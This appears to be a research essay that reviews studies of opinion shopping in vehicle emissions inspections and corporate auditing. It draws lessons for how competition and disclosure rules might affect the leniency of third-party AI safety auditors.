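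Of the cars inspected, 93% passed. One more nearby station raised the chance of a pass by 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage and the neighbourhood. That is roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival station had about three times the average effect, and additional rivals still had some effect up to about the fifth or sixth.

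The effect varied between stations and cars, as these estimates show.

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby station (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Models from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Models from 2001 onwards | About 0 |
| Luxury cars | About 0 |
| Other cars | +0.11 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |

The difference between older and newer cars suggests that stations were cheating. These cars have a computer that records faults. A mechanic can erase the records before a test, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car has since been driven far enough for the computer to check it again. New York allowed two of these indicators to be unset on models up to 2000, but only one on later models, so this trick was easier on older cars. The evidence is not conclusive, because the comparison covers all model years and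 owners of older cars may also try harder to find a station that will pass them. Still, competition seems to do less damage when the test leaves the inspector less discretion. AI auditors could limit their own discretion by setting their questions and scoring rules before they see a model.

Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than others to switch when rival stations were nearby, which may explain why the pass rates for these cars did not rise. Pass rates also did not rise at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. These stations could not lose customers, so the result for other stations probably comes from competition rather than from neighbouring mechanics teaching one another tricks.

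Bennett and colleagues write that new stations led the race to the bottom, but their estimates support this only in areas with many competing stations. With no rival nearby, a new station's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established station's. The estimates imply that it would become higher only with five rivals nearby, and about 6% of stations had that many. New stations had good reason to compete for customers, since 40% of them closed within a year.

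Licensing did not prevent this. State officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, including at least one at every station, and revoked 66 licences. This is some evidence against relying on the threat of revocation alone to keep licensed AI auditors honest, although a government's audit of a handful of AI auditors may be more thorough than an undercover check of a garage.

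### From one station to two

The New York effect is small, possibly because drivers there already had plenty of choice. Under the 0.2-mile measure, a station can count as having no rivals even if there is another three blocks away that drivers could easily visit. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies towns in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may run inspection stations. About half of these markets had only one firm.

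Between 2015 and 2024, the government let an additional firm into 13 markets. Barahona and colleagues followed cars at least ten years old and compared results for the same car at the same station before and after the new firm arrived. The emissions pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, which roughly halved the number of failures. The pass rate for the whole inspection, which also covers safety, rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The increase began about six months before the new firm opened, perhaps because existing stations wanted a reputation for easy passes before drivers had a choice.

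Most of the change came when a second firm entered a market, and later entrants added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where many firms compete, they found no clear effect of nearby rivals. That fits their explanation, but the Santiago estimate was too imprecise to rule out effects of up to 3 percentage points.

Chilean stations cannot repair cars, sell parts or advertise, so they gained only inspection business from passing a car. Government inspectors also visited weekly without notice. These conditions make the size of the effect more striking, but the estimates are smaller and noisier without an allowance for a separate long-term trend at each station. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% where a competitor entered, but this estimate comes from only seven such markets, and the increase faded after two years. Traffic accidents did not increase.

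Barahona and colleagues explain the result as a failure to coordinate. Two stations share a fixed number of drivers, so if both were honest, they would do just as well and avoid the risk of losing their concessions. But each expects the other to be lenient and fears losing its customers. Barahona and colleagues propose having firms bid for the right to be an area's only operator, as some other countries do. Alternatively, the government could assign each driver to a station and tax those who switch.

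The Chilean study is more relevant to AI than the New York one, because a developer that needs a particular question answered may have only one or two qualified auditors to choose from. If the same pattern held for AI, adding a second specialist in biological risks would encourage leniency more than adding a tenth auditor of chatbots. But a sole inspector in Chile can be strict without losing business because drivers must have a certificate. A sole AI auditor would have the same protection only if developers had to be audited.

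### The opinion a company would have received

Auditing company accounts is closer to auditing AI than vehicle inspection is, because it takes months and requires knowledge of the client. The auditor then gives an opinion, which is usually clean. In an unfavourable opinion, the auditor warns investors of a serious problem, most often doubt about whether the company can stay in business.

Early American studies of companies that changed auditor found that the new auditor's first opinion was generally no more favourable than the old one's last, and concluded that shopping for an opinion was futile. In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Lennox (2000) instead used British data to estimate what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditor.

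Suppose a failing company has a 60% chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 40% chance if it changes. It gains by changing, even though many companies in its position will still get an unfavourable opinion from the new auditor. Another company might have a 30% chance with its present auditor and a 50% chance with a new one. That company shops for a better opinion by keeping its auditor, so a study of auditor changes alone would miss it.

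Lennox's method has two steps:

- A statistical model predicts each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion from its previous opinion and its finances, including profits, debts and size. The model lets these factors count differently for companies that change auditor, so it gives each company one prediction for staying and another for changing.
- A second model tests whether companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when the prediction for staying was worse than the prediction for changing.

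In Britain, the gap between the predictions strongly predicted which companies changed auditor. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) found the same in American data for 1996 to 1998, which suggests that the earlier American studies differed because of their method. Lennox estimated that shopping motivated 17% of dismissals, or about 140 of the 828 in his sample. The sample also included 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor, so shopping by dismissal was uncommon overall.

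These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than others. One of Lennox's explanations is that a late change gives the new auditor less time to find problems. An AI developer could get a similar advantage by hiring a new auditor a few days before a release.

Lennox also found that audit committees, the groups of board members who oversee a company's audit, were more likely to disapprove of dismissing an auditor when shopping seemed to be the motive. Independent members were then more likely to leave the committee, though it is unclear from the records whether they resigned or managers removed them. This is a warning for arrangements such as OpenAI's with Transluce, in which a board committee receives the full findings but the public does not.

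The weakness of the method is that it has to predict the opinion a company would have received, which nobody observes. The prediction would be wrong for a company whose existing auditor knew of a problem that did not appear in the financial data.

### Avoiding a warning or avoiding a mistake

A more favourable opinion can also be the correct one. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) found that American companies avoided warnings that they might not survive by switching offices within the same audit firm. The companies that succeeded tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy, and they chose offices that gave few false warnings. Their later accounts were of higher quality than those of companies whose attempts failed. Many of them therefore seem to have left an auditor who was too pessimistic. An AI developer could have an equally good reason to leave an auditor whose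 tests kept raising false alarms.

A new auditor can also miss a problem without being lenient. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that British managers changed auditors to avoid bad reports, but also that these changes made reports less accurate because the new auditors knew less about the company. He warned that compulsory changes could also make audits less accurate.

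Evidence on companies in financial distress is less favourable to shoppers. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research on more than 11,000 such companies from 2004 to 2012. According to the American Accounting Association, false or mistaken figures were significantly more common in the accounts of companies that shopped, and those that changed auditor accounted for the whole difference. CFO magazine, apparently describing the same research, reports that shoppers tended to move to smaller audit firms with weak reputations. The firms and offices that took on the most shoppers also did poorer work for their other clients. If AI auditors followed the same pattern, a developer's move to a little-known auditor after a harsh report would be concerning.

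Shopping may also depend on who within the audit firm makes the decision. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain could get a better opinion by changing audit firm, but not by changing the partner in charge. It contrasts this with evidence from China, where changing partner did help. An AI developer that objects to an investigator could similarly ask the audit firm to send someone else, and outsiders would see no change of firm.

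### Competition between local audit firms

Competition seems to make this kind of shopping easier. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (2016), by Newton and colleagues, applied Lennox's approach to auditors' opinions on internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. It found that American companies succeeded in shopping for clean opinions, mainly where auditors competed strongly. *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* (2013), by Newton, Wang and Wilkins, had already found that companies in local markets with more competition among auditors were more likely to correct their published accounts later.

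Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012) reached the opposite conclusion in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*. Auditors in local markets dominated by a few large audit firms were more tolerant of clients that used accounting judgments to meet analysts' profit forecasts. An auditor with little competition may have less reason to work hard or improve its methods.

The findings probably differ partly because the studies use different measures. Published accounts are corrected only after somebody finds a mistake, so corrections could be more common in competitive markets partly because more auditors are available to find mistakes. Judgments that flatter a company can stay within the rules and never lead to a correction. Cities with many auditors also have different companies from cities with few, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they observe.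 The Chilean study is stronger evidence of competition's effects because it followed the same stations before and after a rival entered.

Both accounting results could apply to AI at once. Competition might make auditors more willing to pass a developer on a question with a clear threshold, while a dominant auditor might become complacent about matters of judgment, such as whether a developer's monitoring is good enough.

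### What it costs to change auditor

*Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2015) estimates how much American listed companies value being able to choose their auditor, based on the fees they paid and the firms they chose. A company that keeps a more expensive auditor when a cheaper one is available shows how much it values the auditor it has. If the law made companies change auditor every ten years, they would lose the equivalent of about $2.7 billion, or nearly $5 billion if they had to change every four years. If any one of the four largest audit firms disappeared, they would lose the equivalent of $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion.

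These are losses to clients, so they leave out any benefit to investors from more independent audits. They also combine different reasons for staying with an auditor, which may include its understanding of the business or its tendency to ask few awkward questions. A similar estimate for AI developers could not separate the expense of briefing a new auditor from the advantage of keeping a lenient one.

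Changing auditor also carries risks that are harder to price. According to the UK's former Competition Commission, these include damage to a company's reputation, since investors may suspect a dispute, and a higher chance of mistakes while the new auditor is learning. The new auditor may also reject an accounting treatment that the old one accepted. A company with a doubtful accounting treatment therefore has reason to keep an auditor that has already approved it, and an AI developer whose auditor has accepted a weak safeguard could have the same reason to stay.

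### Whether clients leave a discredited auditor

DeAngelo's theory predicts that an auditor will lose its other clients if outsiders discover that it was lenient. The most famous example is the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal, but it is hard to interpret because Andersen's remaining clients had to leave. Blouin, Grein and Rountree used these forced departures to study how companies choose a new auditor, separately from why they leave the old one. Many Andersen teams moved to rival firms, so a client could either follow its former auditors or hire new ones. Companies with more to gain from an independent auditor tended to hire new ones, while those with high switching costs tended to follow their old team.

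Andersen's clients may also have feared lawsuits or doubted that the firm could survive. The effects of reputation and lawsuits are easier to separate in Germany and Japan, where investors rarely won damages from auditors. ComROAD, a German technology company audited by KPMG, turned out in 2002 to have invented most of its sales. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that the shares of KPMG's other German clients fell by about 3% around the main revelations. More clients than usual dropped KPMG that year, mostly smaller, recently listed companies.

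In 2006, Japan's financial regulator suspended the audit firm ChuoAoyama for two months after one of its clients, the cosmetics company Kanebo, had falsified its accounts. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) found that about a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients then left. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave.

The pattern of departures suggests that many clients left for a more credible auditor. Newly listed and growing companies often need to raise money from investors, who want accounts they can trust. But most of ChuoAoyama's clients stayed at first, even after a public scandal and an official suspension. The inconvenience of the suspension may also partly explain the Japanese departures.

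Clients can also respond to audit quality before a scandal. American accounting firms reviewed one another's work until a law passed after Enron replaced these reviews with inspections by a public board. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that audit firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a bad one. Published reviews of AI auditors could have a similar effect if developers' customers or investors cared about the results.

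### Second opinions in AI

AI auditing differs from vehicle inspection and company auditing in how much a second opinion costs, how visible the first one is, and how likely someone is to find a mistake.

| Market | Cost of a second opinion | Who can see the first | How a mistake may come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | A small fee and a short drive | The state and the driver | Undercover checks or a retest, rarely any visible harm from one car |
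| Company accounts | High, because a new auditor must learn the business | Investors | Bankruptcy, corrected accounts, official inspections |
| AI safety audits | Low for a test of a public model, high for internal access | Often only the developer and the auditor | An incident, another auditor with access, or an employee |

A test that only sends prompts to a public model is most like an emissions test, since a developer can buy several and discard the worst results. An audit with internal access is closer in cost to a company audit, which should make developers less likely to shop around for a favourable auditor. But many AI developers can hide their first auditor's opinion, which a company usually cannot do, so they can try another auditor before anyone outside knows about the unfavourable result.

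American securities rules make changes of auditor hard to hide. In the period that Lennox studied, a listed company had to report a change promptly, along with any disagreement with its auditor and any unfavourable opinion in the previous two years. The audit firm had to notify the regulator separately. According to Lennox, an earlier study found that share prices fell when a notice revealed a disagreement. The rules did not stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, but they gave investors a reason to ask why an auditor had left. A register of AI audits that recorded terminated work could serve the same purpose.
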